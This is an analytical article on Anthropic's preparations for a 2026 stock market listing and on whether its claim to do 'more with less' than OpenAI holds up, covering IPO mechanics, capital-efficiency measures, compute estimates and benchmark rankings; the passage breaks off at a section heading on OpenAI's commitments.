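# Anthropic's first steps toward a stock market listing and its claim to be the capital-efficient AI lab

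## Anthropic, stock market listings and the meaning of capital efficiency

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Seven former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, among them Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, now its president. Its product is Claude, a family of language models that people use through a chat window or a coding tool and that other companies build into their own software. Businesses are its main customers. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts their share of Anthropic's revenue at about 85%, roughly the reverse of the mix at OpenAI. *How Anthropic grew* (Garfinkle, 2025) reports that the company's headcount rose from around 500 in December 2023 to about 2,300 in December 2025.

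Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company under Delaware law whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors therefore have no duty to put returns first. Special classes of shares also give the founders and a trust most of the voting power.

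Investors most often compare Anthropic with its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In January 2026, weeks after the first press reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Daniela Amodei told the business broadcaster CNBC that the company does "more with less" than its competitors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has similarly said "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center" (Fortune, 2026). But Anthropic needs data centres to earn revenue, since it can't sell Claude without chips to run it on. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

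### How a US listing works

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. In the United States, a company must first register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The law firm Gibson Dunn's *IPO Guidebook* (2026) allows six to twelve months for planning before the formal kickoff meeting, then four to six months or longer for the offering itself. *The IPO* (Brod, Fleisher and Povilonis, 2023) allows six to nine months for the offering.

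A company preparing to list usually starts with lawyers, who review its contracts, share register, past stock grants and dealings with insiders. They later help draft the prospectus, which describes the business, its accounts, its risks and the terms of the sale. Preparing the accounts takes longer. A company with annual revenue above $1.235 billion must normally provide three years of audited statements, while a smaller one needs two, and Gibson Dunn says that preparing financial statements often causes delays. The company also has to put its internal controls in order, which is a large job for a business whose revenue multiplies within a year. These controls are the routines that keep its books accurate, such as rules on who may approve a payment and who checks an estimate. After the listing, executives and auditors must attest to the controls, and the company must disclose any serious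 weakness in them.

Next the company chooses its underwriters, the investment banks that help to price the offering and sell the shares, though the order can vary. Skadden's *SEC Expands Accommodations for Issuers Submitting Draft Registration Statements* (2025) describes a rule change that lets a company leave the banks' names out of its first draft, so the regulator can start its review before the company has formally hired them.

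That draft is a confidential version of the Form S-1, the registration document that contains the prospectus. SEC staff take about four weeks to send their first comments, and several rounds usually follow. They check whether the disclosure is complete and follows the rules, but they do not judge whether the shares are a good investment (SEC, *Updated Investor Bulletin*). During the review, the company may privately ask large investors whether they are interested. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted its draft, which "gives us the option to go public". A company that drops its plans at this stage can keep both the draft and its correspondence with the regulator private, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Expands Accommodations for Confidential Draft Registration Statements*. PitchBook (2026) reports that OpenAI has also submitted a confidential draft.

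The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* requires the company to publish the S-1 and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Anthropic published on 26 October 2026, 21 weeks after its confidential draft, compared with 8 to 14 weeks in Gibson Dunn's illustrative timetable. It left the price range and the number of shares blank. Even so, the figures in an S-1 deserve more trust than figures the press gets from unnamed investors, because people who buy in the offering can sue over a material misstatement without proving intent to deceive.

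Executives then spend a week or two on a roadshow, presenting the company to fund managers while the underwriters compile an order book of how many shares each would take and at what price. The underwriters have conflicting incentives, since a higher price raises their fee but a lower one pleases the clients who buy. Once the SEC declares the registration effective, the company and the underwriters set the price, typically that evening, and trading opens the next day. Existing shareholders usually agree not to sell for about 180 days.

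The company can cancel the listing until the evening the shares are priced. Brod and colleagues explain that the underwriters sign the agreement to buy the shares only when the order book makes them confident they can sell them all, and that the company commits to selling in the same agreement. Hiring lawyers, commissioning audits, picking banks, submitting a draft, publishing the S-1 and presenting to investors all cost money, but none of them obliges the company to sell any shares. Publishing the S-1 is the hardest step to undo, because competitors, customers and suppliers will have read the accounts. News that a company has hired a law firm is therefore weak evidence that it will list, and even weaker evidence of when.

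### Why AI companies need so much capital

Training a language model means running many thousands of chips for weeks or months to fit the model to its data. The company pays for this before the model earns anything, and it has to start on the next model soon after to stay competitive. Inference, which is running the trained model to answer users, costs money with every request. Most software companies can serve an extra customer for almost nothing, but an AI company needs more compute (chips, data centres and power) to serve more customers, so its costs rise as it grows.

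Compute also takes years to build, and AI companies sign contracts for it long before they know how much they will need. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentary by capefearadvisors on filings by Anthropic and its suppliers, cites a twenty-year lease on a Kentucky site whose owner will deliver the capacity over 2027 and 2028. A company that overestimates demand pays for idle machines, while one that underestimates it must turn customers away or rent short-term compute at a higher price than under a multi-year contract.

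Because of this delay, three quantities that news reports often run together can be very far apart. Take an invented AI company, Alder. Suppose that in 2026 Alder signs a contract to rent $50 billion of compute over five years, starting in 2028, with nothing to pay in advance. Its compute commitments rise by $50 billion on the day it signs. Its spending does not change at all until 2028, when the contract begins to cost $10 billion a year. Cash burn is something else again:

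cash burn = cash paid out − cash received

If Alder's customers pay it $12 billion in 2028 and its other bills come to $1 billion, it burns no cash that year despite its spending. If they pay $4 billion, it burns $7 billion, which it has to raise from investors or lenders.

Some commitments are also easier to cancel than others. capefearadvisors describes an agreement for Anthropic to rent capacity from SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side can cancel with ninety days' notice. Each full year of the agreement adds $15 billion to Anthropic's headline commitments, but if Anthropic cancelled, it would owe less than $4 billion for the notice period.

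### Four measures of capital efficiency

Capital efficiency is how much revenue or capability a company gets for each dollar of investors' money it uses. That leaves open what to put above the line and what below it. Four versions matter for the comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the last two are only loosely about investors' money:

- Revenue per dollar raised = annual revenue ÷ total money raised from investors
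- Revenue per dollar of operating cost = annual revenue ÷ annual operating cost (above 1, the company makes an operating profit; below 1, a loss)
- Commitments to revenue = outstanding compute commitments ÷ annual revenue (a lower figure looks better)
- Capability per dollar of compute = score on a chosen test ÷ money spent on compute to train the model

Give Alder a larger rival, Birch, and the four disagree.

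| | Alder | Birch | Who looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $5bn | $10bn | |
| Money raised from investors | $10bn | $25bn | |
| Annual operating cost | $8bn | $12.5bn | |
| Compute commitments | $60bn | $80bn | |
| Compute cost of training the latest model | $3bn | $5bn | |
| Test score of that model | 60 | 70 | |
| **Revenue per dollar raised** | 0.50 | 0.40 | Alder |
| **Revenue per dollar of operating cost** | 0.63 | 0.80 | Birch |
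| **Commitments to revenue** | 12 | 8 | Birch |
| **Test points per $1bn of training compute** | 20 | 14 | Alder |

Alder's president could go on television and say that Alder does more with less, and so could Birch's. Both would be telling the truth.

Each ratio can mislead. The first, revenue divided by money raised, counts money the company has not yet used, so a company that closes a large funding round shortly before its IPO looks less efficient overnight even if its business has not changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Dividing revenue by the $10 billion difference instead of the $141 billion would make the company look fourteen times as efficient.

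Operating costs are hard to compare because companies choose what to count. Kwok notes in a May 2026 Reuters column, *Anthropic’s turbo-growth is only half the AI story*, that Anthropic's adjusted operating profit includes the full cost of training new models but excludes share-based pay. This treats training fairly strictly and pay leniently. A rival that made the opposite choices would report a figure that nobody could sensibly compare with Anthropic's.

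The ratio of commitments to revenue shows how much a company has bet on its own growth, which is arguably not a measure of efficiency. It also ignores how long the commitments last. A $60 billion commitment is $3 billion a year over twenty years, but $15 billion a year over four. Capability per dollar of compute comes closest to the plain meaning of "more with less", but outsiders can seldom calculate it because companies rarely publish what a training run cost. Test points are also not equally hard to gain. Going from 60 to 70 may be far harder than from 50 to 60, in which case Birch's extra $2 billion was better spent than the ratio suggests.

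### Run-rate revenue and reported revenue

Three of the four formulas use annual revenue, but for private companies the press usually reports run-rate revenue, which scales up a recent short period, often one month, to a year. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Kwok's account of Anthropic's method, which Kwok got from a person familiar with the matter. By that account, Anthropic takes its last 28 days of usage-based sales, multiplies them by 13 to cover 364 days, and adds one month of subscription income multiplied by 12.

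Annualizing recent revenue is legitimate, but a growing company's run rate always exceeds its revenue over the past year. If sales start at $100 million in January and rise by 10% each month, the year's revenue is about $2.1 billion, while the run rate in December is $3.4 billion. Anthropic grew much faster than that. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was a little over $16 billion, according to the quarterly figures in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Its run rate at the end of July was four times as much, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn*.

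The choice between run rate and reported revenue can change which company comes out ahead. Suppose Alder is growing quickly and has a run rate of $8 billion, while Birch is growing slowly and has a run rate of $10.4 billion. The ratio of commitments to run rate is then 7.5 for Alder and 7.7 for Birch, which puts Alder ahead, although it trailed badly when the ratio used reported revenue. Mixing the two kinds of figure is a worse error. Dividing Alder's $8 billion run rate by its $8 billion of costs over the past year gives a ratio of 1, which makes Alder appear to have broken even in a year when it lost $3 billion.

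## The first reports of preparations for a listing, December 2025 and January 2026

On 2 December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had hired Wilson Sonsini, a large Californian law firm, to start work on an IPO that could come as soon as 2026. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the decision told the newspaper that Anthropic had chosen the firm "in recent days", according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races OpenAI to go public*, which reprints the story's opening. Several unnamed people said Anthropic had also discussed a possible IPO with big investment banks. They described those talks as preliminary and informal, which the reporters took to mean that the company was not close to picking its underwriters.

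The Decoder's *Anthropic prepares for a potential IPO race with OpenAI* cites a Financial Times source who said Anthropic was working through an internal checklist of changes needed before an IPO. Such a list would normally include audited accounts and internal controls, which are worth having even if a company never lists. One of the newspaper's sources thought a 2026 listing was possible, while another warned that this was probably too optimistic.

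Wilson Sonsini was a natural choice. *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (Nusca, 2025) notes that it had worked on the IPOs of Google, LinkedIn and Lyft. The firm had also advised Anthropic since 2022, including on the commercial side of Amazon's investments. The hiring was a smaller event than the headlines suggested, because giving a new task to lawyers who already know the company costs little and commits it to very little.

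The press also pointed to Krishna Rao, whom Anthropic had hired as chief financial officer in 2024. Rao had spent six years at the home-rental company Airbnb and played a key part in its listing. The Decoder counts his appointment among the steps pointing toward an IPO. That is a reasonable inference, but a company growing as fast as Anthropic needed an experienced finance chief anyway, and many of the best candidates will have taken a company public before.

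Anthropic was also negotiating a private funding round at a valuation of more than $300 billion, up from a recent $183 billion, so it had another way to raise money and no pressing need to list. The round is also a reason to treat the story with some caution. Private investors pay more readily when they can see a way to sell their shares later, so anyone with a stake in the round stood to gain from talk of an IPO. The Decoder reported that investors were already urging Anthropic to list before OpenAI. The newspaper's sources are not publicly known, and they may have had no motive to encourage such talk.

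### What Anthropic said

An unnamed Anthropic spokesperson told the Financial Times that it was "fairly standard practice" for companies of Anthropic's scale to "effectively operate as if they are publicly traded companies", according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans an IPO as early as 2026, FT reports* (2025). The spokesperson added, "We haven't made any decisions about when or even whether to go public".

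The spokesperson's reply neither confirmed nor disputed the hiring of the law firm, the talks with banks or the checklist, but suggested that such steps were routine. Other outlets made the reply sound firmer than it was. Edwards (2025) wrote in *Anthropic considers IPO despite warnings that excess liquidity is blowing a bubble* that the company "denied it has made any such plans", although the spokesperson had denied only that it had decided to list, not that it was planning for a listing.

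Anthropic at first did not answer Reuters. In a later version of the agency's report, published by Daily Sabah as *Anthropic explores IPO plans as it contends OpenAI*, a spokesperson told Reuters that the company had not decided when or even whether it would list. A person familiar with Anthropic also told Edwards, who writes for Fortune, that the company had made no definitive decision. This person said it was routine for a company of this size to consider an IPO, because it is hard to keep asking private investors for billions more when they can see no way to cash out. That is a good argument for listing eventually, but it doesn't establish when, and Anthropic's private investors turned out to be very patient. In May 2026 they put in another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

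The first statement from a named executive came two days after the Financial Times story. Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's chief communications officer, told an audience in New York on 4 December that the company had no immediate plans to go public (Axios, *Anthropic has no immediate plans to go public, comms chief says*, 2025). This did not rule out a later listing. Anthropic submitted its confidential draft to the regulator six months later, and its shares were trading within a year.

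De Marigny's statement may well have been accurate at the time, but it was also what a company preparing an IPO could be expected to say. US securities law bars a company from offering shares to the public before it files a registration statement, and the regulator reads "offering" broadly enough to cover publicity that stirs investors' interest. Lawyers therefore tend to advise a company that might list to say as little as possible about it. Anthropic announced its draft registration statement in June 2026 under Rule 135, which allows a company to give bare notice of a planned offering, and left out the price and the number of shares. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had similarly said that an IPO was not in the company's near-term plans, although Reuters had reported that OpenAI was preparing for one.

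### Anthropic beside SpaceX and OpenAI

In January 2026 Erin Griffith and Lauren Hirsch reported in The New York Times that Anthropic was taking early steps toward a listing, and discussed it alongside OpenAI and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. They cited unnamed sources and credited part of their account to the Financial Times. That part adds no independent evidence, so a reader who saw the same fact in both newspapers, and again in Reuters and Fortune, could easily have thought it better supported than it was.

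SpaceX was the furthest along. It was already sounding out bankers in December, according to The Economist's *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic fuel mega IPO ambitions*. Early that month, Bloomberg's sources said SpaceX was considering a listing in mid or late 2026 and expected to raise more than $30 billion. Musk then called the information "accurate", as Oninvest's *SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic* recounts. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given reporters anything comparable. By January SpaceX had interviewed banks, and the Financial Times reported that it was "lining up" four of them, though it had not made a final decision, according to The Week's *Will SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic make 2026 the year of mega tech*.

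Interviewing banks is a bigger step than the informal conversations Anthropic was having. Banks regularly talk to large private companies in the hope of future business, and those talks may lead to nothing. In an interview, banks compete for a specific role, usually by presenting their own estimates of what the shares would sell for.

In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation. Until then, many of its investors had held rights to a capped share of profits, which would have been awkward to sell on a stock exchange. The conversion removed a serious obstacle to a listing, one that Anthropic didn't face because it was already a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares.

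Anthropic chose lawyers for an IPO before OpenAI, which later picked two firms, Cooley and Wachtell Lipton. *OpenAI Selects Law Firms Cooley, Wachtell for IPO Prep*, by Pau and Muppidi, calls this one of OpenAI's first concrete steps toward a listing, and one that usually comes before a company appoints banks. By that standard, Anthropic had taken its first concrete step by the start of December. Nusca's description of the two companies as in "a dead heat" was too generous to OpenAI, though Anthropic was ahead by only one inexpensive step.

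### What could have delayed a listing

The most obvious risk to a listing was the stock market. On the day of the Financial Times story, the Bank of England warned that US share prices were close to their most stretched since the dotcom bubble, and that it was particularly concerned about AI companies. Edwards discussed the news about Anthropic alongside this warning and several like it. Anthropic's lawyers and accountants could have kept working after a sharp fall in technology shares, but the company might then have finished its prospectus and found no buyers at a price it would accept.

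The size of the three offerings was another difficulty. The Economist noted that any one of them could be the biggest in America since the Chinese retailer Alibaba sold $25 billion of shares in 2014. The world record, held by the oil company Saudi Aramco, was a little under $30 billion. If all three companies listed in the same year, they would be seeking money from many of the same fund managers, and a bad start by one could hurt the others. Ryan Dzierniejko, a capital markets lawyer at Skadden, says in Bloomberg's *SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic IPOs Drive Work to Big Law Practices* that a large offering can encourage other companies to list, but can make them more cautious if the shares price badly or fall afterwards.

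SpaceX listed first and raised $75 billion. The total rose to $86.2 billion when the underwriters used their option to sell extra shares, as they typically do when a share price rises in early trading. The listing set a strong precedent for Anthropic, but nobody could have counted on that in January.

### How the reports held up

The table below sorts the main claims by how well supported they were in January 2026 and compares them with what came later. At the time, named sources had confirmed few of them.

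| Claim | Support in January 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had hired Wilson Sonsini for IPO work | Two unnamed people | The October 2026 prospectus names the firm as counsel |
| Anthropic was working through an internal checklist | One unnamed person | Plausible, but no direct confirmation |
| Anthropic had held informal talks with banks | Multiple unnamed people | Bank talks were still early in late March 2026 |
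| Anthropic was not close to choosing underwriters | The reporters' inference from those talks | Consistent with the position in March |
| Anthropic could list in 2026 | Unnamed people, who disagreed | Trading began on 19 November 2026 |
| Anthropic had no immediate plans to list | A named executive | Draft submitted on 1 June 2026 |
| Anthropic had not decided whether to list | Its spokesperson | The June notice still called a listing an "option" |
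| Rao's hiring pointed to an IPO | Inference from Rao's career | Rao led briefings for investors before the sale |

The hiring of Wilson Sonsini has the strongest confirmation. Law360's *Wilson Sonsini, Freshfields Advise Anthropic's IPO Filing* also reports that the firm advised Anthropic on the public filing of 26 October 2026, together with Freshfields. By then more firms had joined the legal work, and Bar & Bench's *Which law firms are advising on Anthropic's IPO?* lists five. The October 2026 prospectus shows that Wilson Sonsini did the work, but only the newspaper's two sources say that Anthropic hired it in the last days of November 2025.

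The reports about banks also look accurate, but the Financial Times was right to play down the informal talks of December, which did not quickly turn into appointments. On 27 March 2026, almost four months after the first story, Anthropic had held only "early discussions" with banks about leading roles, according to Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026). Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley were the likely candidates. The Next Web's *Anthropic is targeting an IPO the size of the largest ever* reports that all three ended up working on the listing.

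Gibson Dunn's timetable would put a listing between October 2026 and June 2027, or later, if Anthropic's planning began around the start of December 2025. So the person who thought 2026 possible and the person who thought it optimistic were both being sensible. Anthropic began trading 352 days after the date of the story, near the fast end of that range. It may have had a head start, since Rao had been in the job since 2024 and the lawyers already knew the company.

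Anthropic's early steps were to hire a law firm, draw up a list and hold some conversations. These were real preparations, but easy to drop. The Financial Times described them accurately and with more restraint than some of the outlets that repeated the story. A reader in December could reasonably have put the chance of a 2026 listing at one half, even though the shares did later begin trading.

The press was more accurate about the order in which the companies would list. SpaceX had prepared the most by January and listed first. Anthropic followed in November, when OpenAI, which had also submitted a confidential draft, was considering a 2027 listing, according to The Next Web. Three companies are too few to show that early readiness predicts the order of listing, and Anthropic and OpenAI were close enough in their preparations in January that either could have listed before the other.

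In January 2026 Anthropic had not yet published audited accounts, so outsiders had to judge its finances from leaked figures and what its executives chose to say.

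## The "do more with less" interview of January 2026

Daniela Amodei made the case for Anthropic's efficiency in a CNBC interview on 3 January 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Criticizes Overspending by Rivals*, she said that Anthropic had always worked with "a fraction of what our competitors have had" in computing power and money, yet had offered "the most powerful, most performant models for the majority of the past several years". In effect, she was claiming a high capability per dollar of compute. Outsiders can check both what Anthropic used and how its models performed.

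### Ways of needing less compute

CNBC described a strategy of better training data, more effective post-training and products that cost less to run. Better data lowers the cost of pretraining, the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text. The arithmetic in such a run comes to roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it reads. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If staff strip out duplicates, spam and garbled pages, and the model learns just as much from the 5 trillion tokens that remain, the compute bill halves. The real saving is smaller, because the filtering costs money too and good text is scarce.

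Post-training is further training after pretraining, the main training run. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or give it math and programming problems and reward the attempts that a computer can verify as correct. On hard problems, this can bring gains that would otherwise require a much larger pretraining run. But a model that has learned to reason at length writes more text for each answer, so some of the compute saved in training is used later to run the model.

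Post-training was hardly an advantage unique to Anthropic either. OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

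CNBC presented the strategy as a bet that the next stage of competition would not depend on who could afford the largest pretraining runs. The bet is less daring than it sounds, because those runs are only a small part of a lab's bill. Most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final runs that produced its models, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and other labs show a similar pattern. A lab that chooses its experiments well can therefore save more than one that only trims its final run.

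In its products, a company can save on inference by sending easy requests to a smaller model, or by processing a long document once and reusing the result for every question about it. Selling to businesses may also help. Daniela Amodei told CNBC that businesses want efficiency and will pay for tools they use often and that bring predictable value. Once a business has built Claude into its systems and trained its staff, switching is expensive, so Anthropic has to spend less to keep that revenue.

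Chang and Hsiao report in *Anthropic champions efficiency over scale in AI infrastructure race* that Anthropic also spreads its work over several cloud companies instead of relying on one. It rents Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A customer whose software runs on all three can use whichever is cheap or available, and can bargain harder with each supplier. Google and Amazon can also charge less for their own chips because they don't pay Nvidia's profit margin.

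This approach also has drawbacks. Engineers must write and tune code for each type of chip, and the cheaper chip may be weaker. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Trainium2, which probably made up about half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, does 23% less computing per unit of power than the rest of the fleet. The flexibility is also limited, because nearly two fifths of Anthropic's computing power was at a single Amazon campus in Indiana, and a company can't move that much work to another cloud on short notice.

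### What cheaper inference does to the cost of a customer

In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, according to press figures that Epoch AI uses. Inference therefore took about 60 cents of every dollar of revenue. At that rate, if an accounting firm paid $1,000 a month for a fixed-price plan, Anthropic would spend about $600 serving it and have about $400 left for training, salaries and everything else.

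Now suppose Anthropic sends half of the firm's requests to a smaller model that costs a third as much to run. The half that stays on the large model still costs $300, while the other half falls from $300 to $100. The total cost of serving the customer falls by a third, from $600 to $400, and the amount left over rises by half, from $400 to $600. The same saving across all of Anthropic's 2025 customers would have been worth $900 million, more than a fifth of the $4.1 billion it spent that year on training its models.

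The saving lasts only if the firm's usage stays the same. If the service gets faster and the firm makes 50% more requests, the cost returns to $600. If the firm paid by use instead, at unchanged prices, it would now pay Anthropic $1,500 for requests that cost the same $600 to serve. Efficiency can therefore make each dollar of compute more profitable, but in both cases Anthropic needs as much compute as before. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports the same pattern across the industry, where compute keeps getting cheaper but usage is growing faster, so total spending still climbs.

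### The $100 billion and the scaling laws

CNBC noted, however, that Anthropic was not "operating on a shoestring", since it had roughly $100 billion of compute commitments, almost fifteen times its cloud bill for 2025. Daniela Amodei expected the total to grow, saying "we will need more compute to be able to just stay at the frontier".

She added that the headline totals for different companies are not "apples to apples", because the deals have different structures. This is a fair warning, but it weakens her own argument. If the totals are not comparable, the gap between Anthropic's $100 billion and OpenAI's $1.4 trillion can't show that Anthropic does more with less.

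There is also a tension between the interview and her brother's best-known research. In 2020 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* with Jared Kaplan, later another founder of Anthropic, and eight others. They measured a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and found that it falls smoothly as compute grows:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

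This holds when the developer balances model size and the amount of data well. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. The finding helped persuade the field that a bigger training run was the surest way to a better model, and it is much of the reason labs now spend so heavily. By that reasoning, a lab with a fraction of its rivals' compute should fall behind.

But halving the compute raises the loss by only about 3.5%. That matters, since labs will pay for a tenfold increase in compute to lower the loss by 11%, but a lab could make up the difference with methods that get twice as much from each operation. The scaling law describes what extra compute does when the methods stay the same, while better data and training shift the whole curve. This was roughly Daniela Amodei's position. Chang and Hsiao recount that she accepted that the scaling law still holds but denied that it is the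 only route to success.

The weakness in this answer is that rivals can quickly adopt better methods too, and then the lab with more compute is ahead again. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained V3.2, released in December 2025, with about an eighth of the operations that Anthropic had used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months earlier. V3.2 still scored higher on the index, at 146.6 against 141.8. A lab that leads in efficiency probably has to regain that lead every few months.

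Dario Amodei has a different reason for restraint. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reports, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was confident of the technical progress but less sure when the revenue would follow, and that even a slight miscalculation could sink the company. Daniela Amodei had drawn the same distinction in January, between a "technology curve" and a slower "economic curve" of adoption, and had warned that buying too much compute early could leave a company with fixed costs it can't sustain. This removes most of the contradiction, because a person can believe that more compute makes better models and still hesitate to commit to buying it before there are customers to pay for it.

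### How much compute Anthropic had

Epoch AI measures each lab's compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic. OpenAI has published how much electrical power its data centres draw, which Epoch AI converts into chips. For Anthropic at the end of 2024 no such figure exists, so Epoch AI worked from money instead. It estimated that Anthropic was then spending on cloud computing at a rate of $3.58 billion a year, and that an H100-equivalent cost it $1.95 an hour:

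$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

The table compares Anthropic with OpenAI on Epoch AI's central estimates and on the press reports of spending that it relies on.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending, 2024 | $2.5bn | $6.8bn | 37% |
| Cloud spending, 2025 | $6.8bn | $16.3bn | 42% |
| H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | 209,000 | 384,000 | 54% |
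| H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 1.19m | 1.74m | 68% |
| Data centre power, end of 2025 | 1.4 GW | 1.9 GW | 74% |

Anthropic had less on every line, but the "fraction" ranges from about a third to about three quarters. Some of the spread comes from differences in method. When Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute for the end of 2024 from spending, as it does for Anthropic, it gets 506,000, which would lower Anthropic's fraction from 54% to 41%. The 1.4-gigawatt figure comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. That is a weak source, though OpenAI had more reason to understate its rival's capacity than to exaggerate it.

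The gap between 42% of the spending and 68% of the computing power in 2025 is harder to explain. If both fleets grew at a steady rate through the year, Anthropic paid roughly a third less for each unit of compute. That would be a real efficiency, due more to cheaper chips than to better research. But if much of Anthropic's capacity came online late in the year, it paid for only a few months of that capacity, and some or all of the apparent discount disappears. Epoch AI considers both explanations possible, along with a difference in accounting.

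Total compute is also the wrong comparison for a claim about building good models, because it includes the compute used to serve users. OpenAI had around a billion users, and about half of its compute in 2025 went to inference. That left about $8 billion for research and training, compared with Anthropic's $4.1 billion. So Anthropic built its models with about half of OpenAI's research and training budget, a gap that methods twice as efficient could close.

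Daniela Amodei's claim that Anthropic had "a fraction of what our competitors have had" is true of OpenAI, likely true of Google and wrong for xAI. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, probably more than Anthropic, though the margins of error overlap heavily. Meta's AI lab had about 1 million, probably somewhat less than Anthropic, although Meta as a whole was far richer. Elon Musk's xAI had about 615,000, and Anthropic had nearly twice that.

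### Whether it had the best models

Anthropic released the first Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. The longest period Daniela Amodei could have had in mind is therefore the 1,026 days from then to the interview. According to Epoch AI's dated scores, an Anthropic model led the index on 124 of those days, or 12%. Claude 3 Opus led for 40 days from the end of February 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 84 days that summer. Google led for 39 days and OpenAI for the rest.

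Anthropic was also behind at the time of the interview. Its best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 150.0, level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released three and a half months before Opus 4.5. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 155.1, and the margins of error did not overlap. At 14 points a year, that gap put Anthropic a little over four months behind.

Accounts from the time also describe Anthropic as catching up. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI’s lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*, cited the annual State of AI Report's finding that OpenAI's once commanding lead had mostly eroded by October 2024. *A Year of Contending Forces*, a summary of the same report, lists Claude among several models that largely closed the gap with OpenAI's GPT-4o before OpenAI moved ahead again with o1. Closing that gap was a considerable achievement for a smaller lab, but it falls well short of leading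 for most of several years.

First place on the index is an unstable measure, though. It has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The forecasting company FutureSearch also ranked the labs differently from Epoch AI. In *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, it asked whether Anthropic and Google would "keep ahead of OpenAI", which assumes they already were ahead.

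Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), amid soaring demand for models that write code and carry out long tasks. This growth would be hard to explain if Claude were second-rate at the work businesses pay for. It might well be true, for example, that Claude was the best model for programmers through much of this period. But Daniela Amodei's claim was about the most powerful models in general, and on the broadest measure available it is wrong.

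The evidence therefore supports the compute half of the claim much better than the other half, at least in comparison with OpenAI. Anthropic could accurately have made the more modest claim that it stayed within months of the leader on about half the leader's budget for research and training, which would still have been impressive.

### Both halves in late 2026

Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI had planned to spend about $50 billion for the year, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, so Anthropic was spending at about four fifths of OpenAI's planned rate. In May, some forecasters already expected each company to finish the year with 5 to 6 gigawatts of computing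 capacity.

About half of Anthropic's third-quarter bill went on more expensive short-term compute, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. In January, Anthropic was worried about buying too much compute, and flexibility looked like a way to save money. Demand then outgrew its contracts, and it had to pay extra for more capacity.

Meanwhile, the claim about models has become easier to defend. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch AI's index, the first Anthropic model to do so since September 2024. It led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, with a margin of error of about three points, and another set of Epoch AI scores puts the two in the opposite order. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two by November. Anthropic now had a contender for the world's best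 model, but it was spending almost as much on compute as OpenAI to get it.

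## Anthropic's spending compared with OpenAI's at the start of 2026

Press comparisons in January 2026 usually put OpenAI's compute commitments at about $1.4 trillion and Anthropic's at about $100 billion. These totals are hard to compare because OpenAI's began as an estimate of what a certain amount of computing capacity would cost, while Anthropic's is close to the sum of a few announced deals. Both totals also mixed signed contracts with plans that could still change.

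### OpenAI's $1.4 trillion

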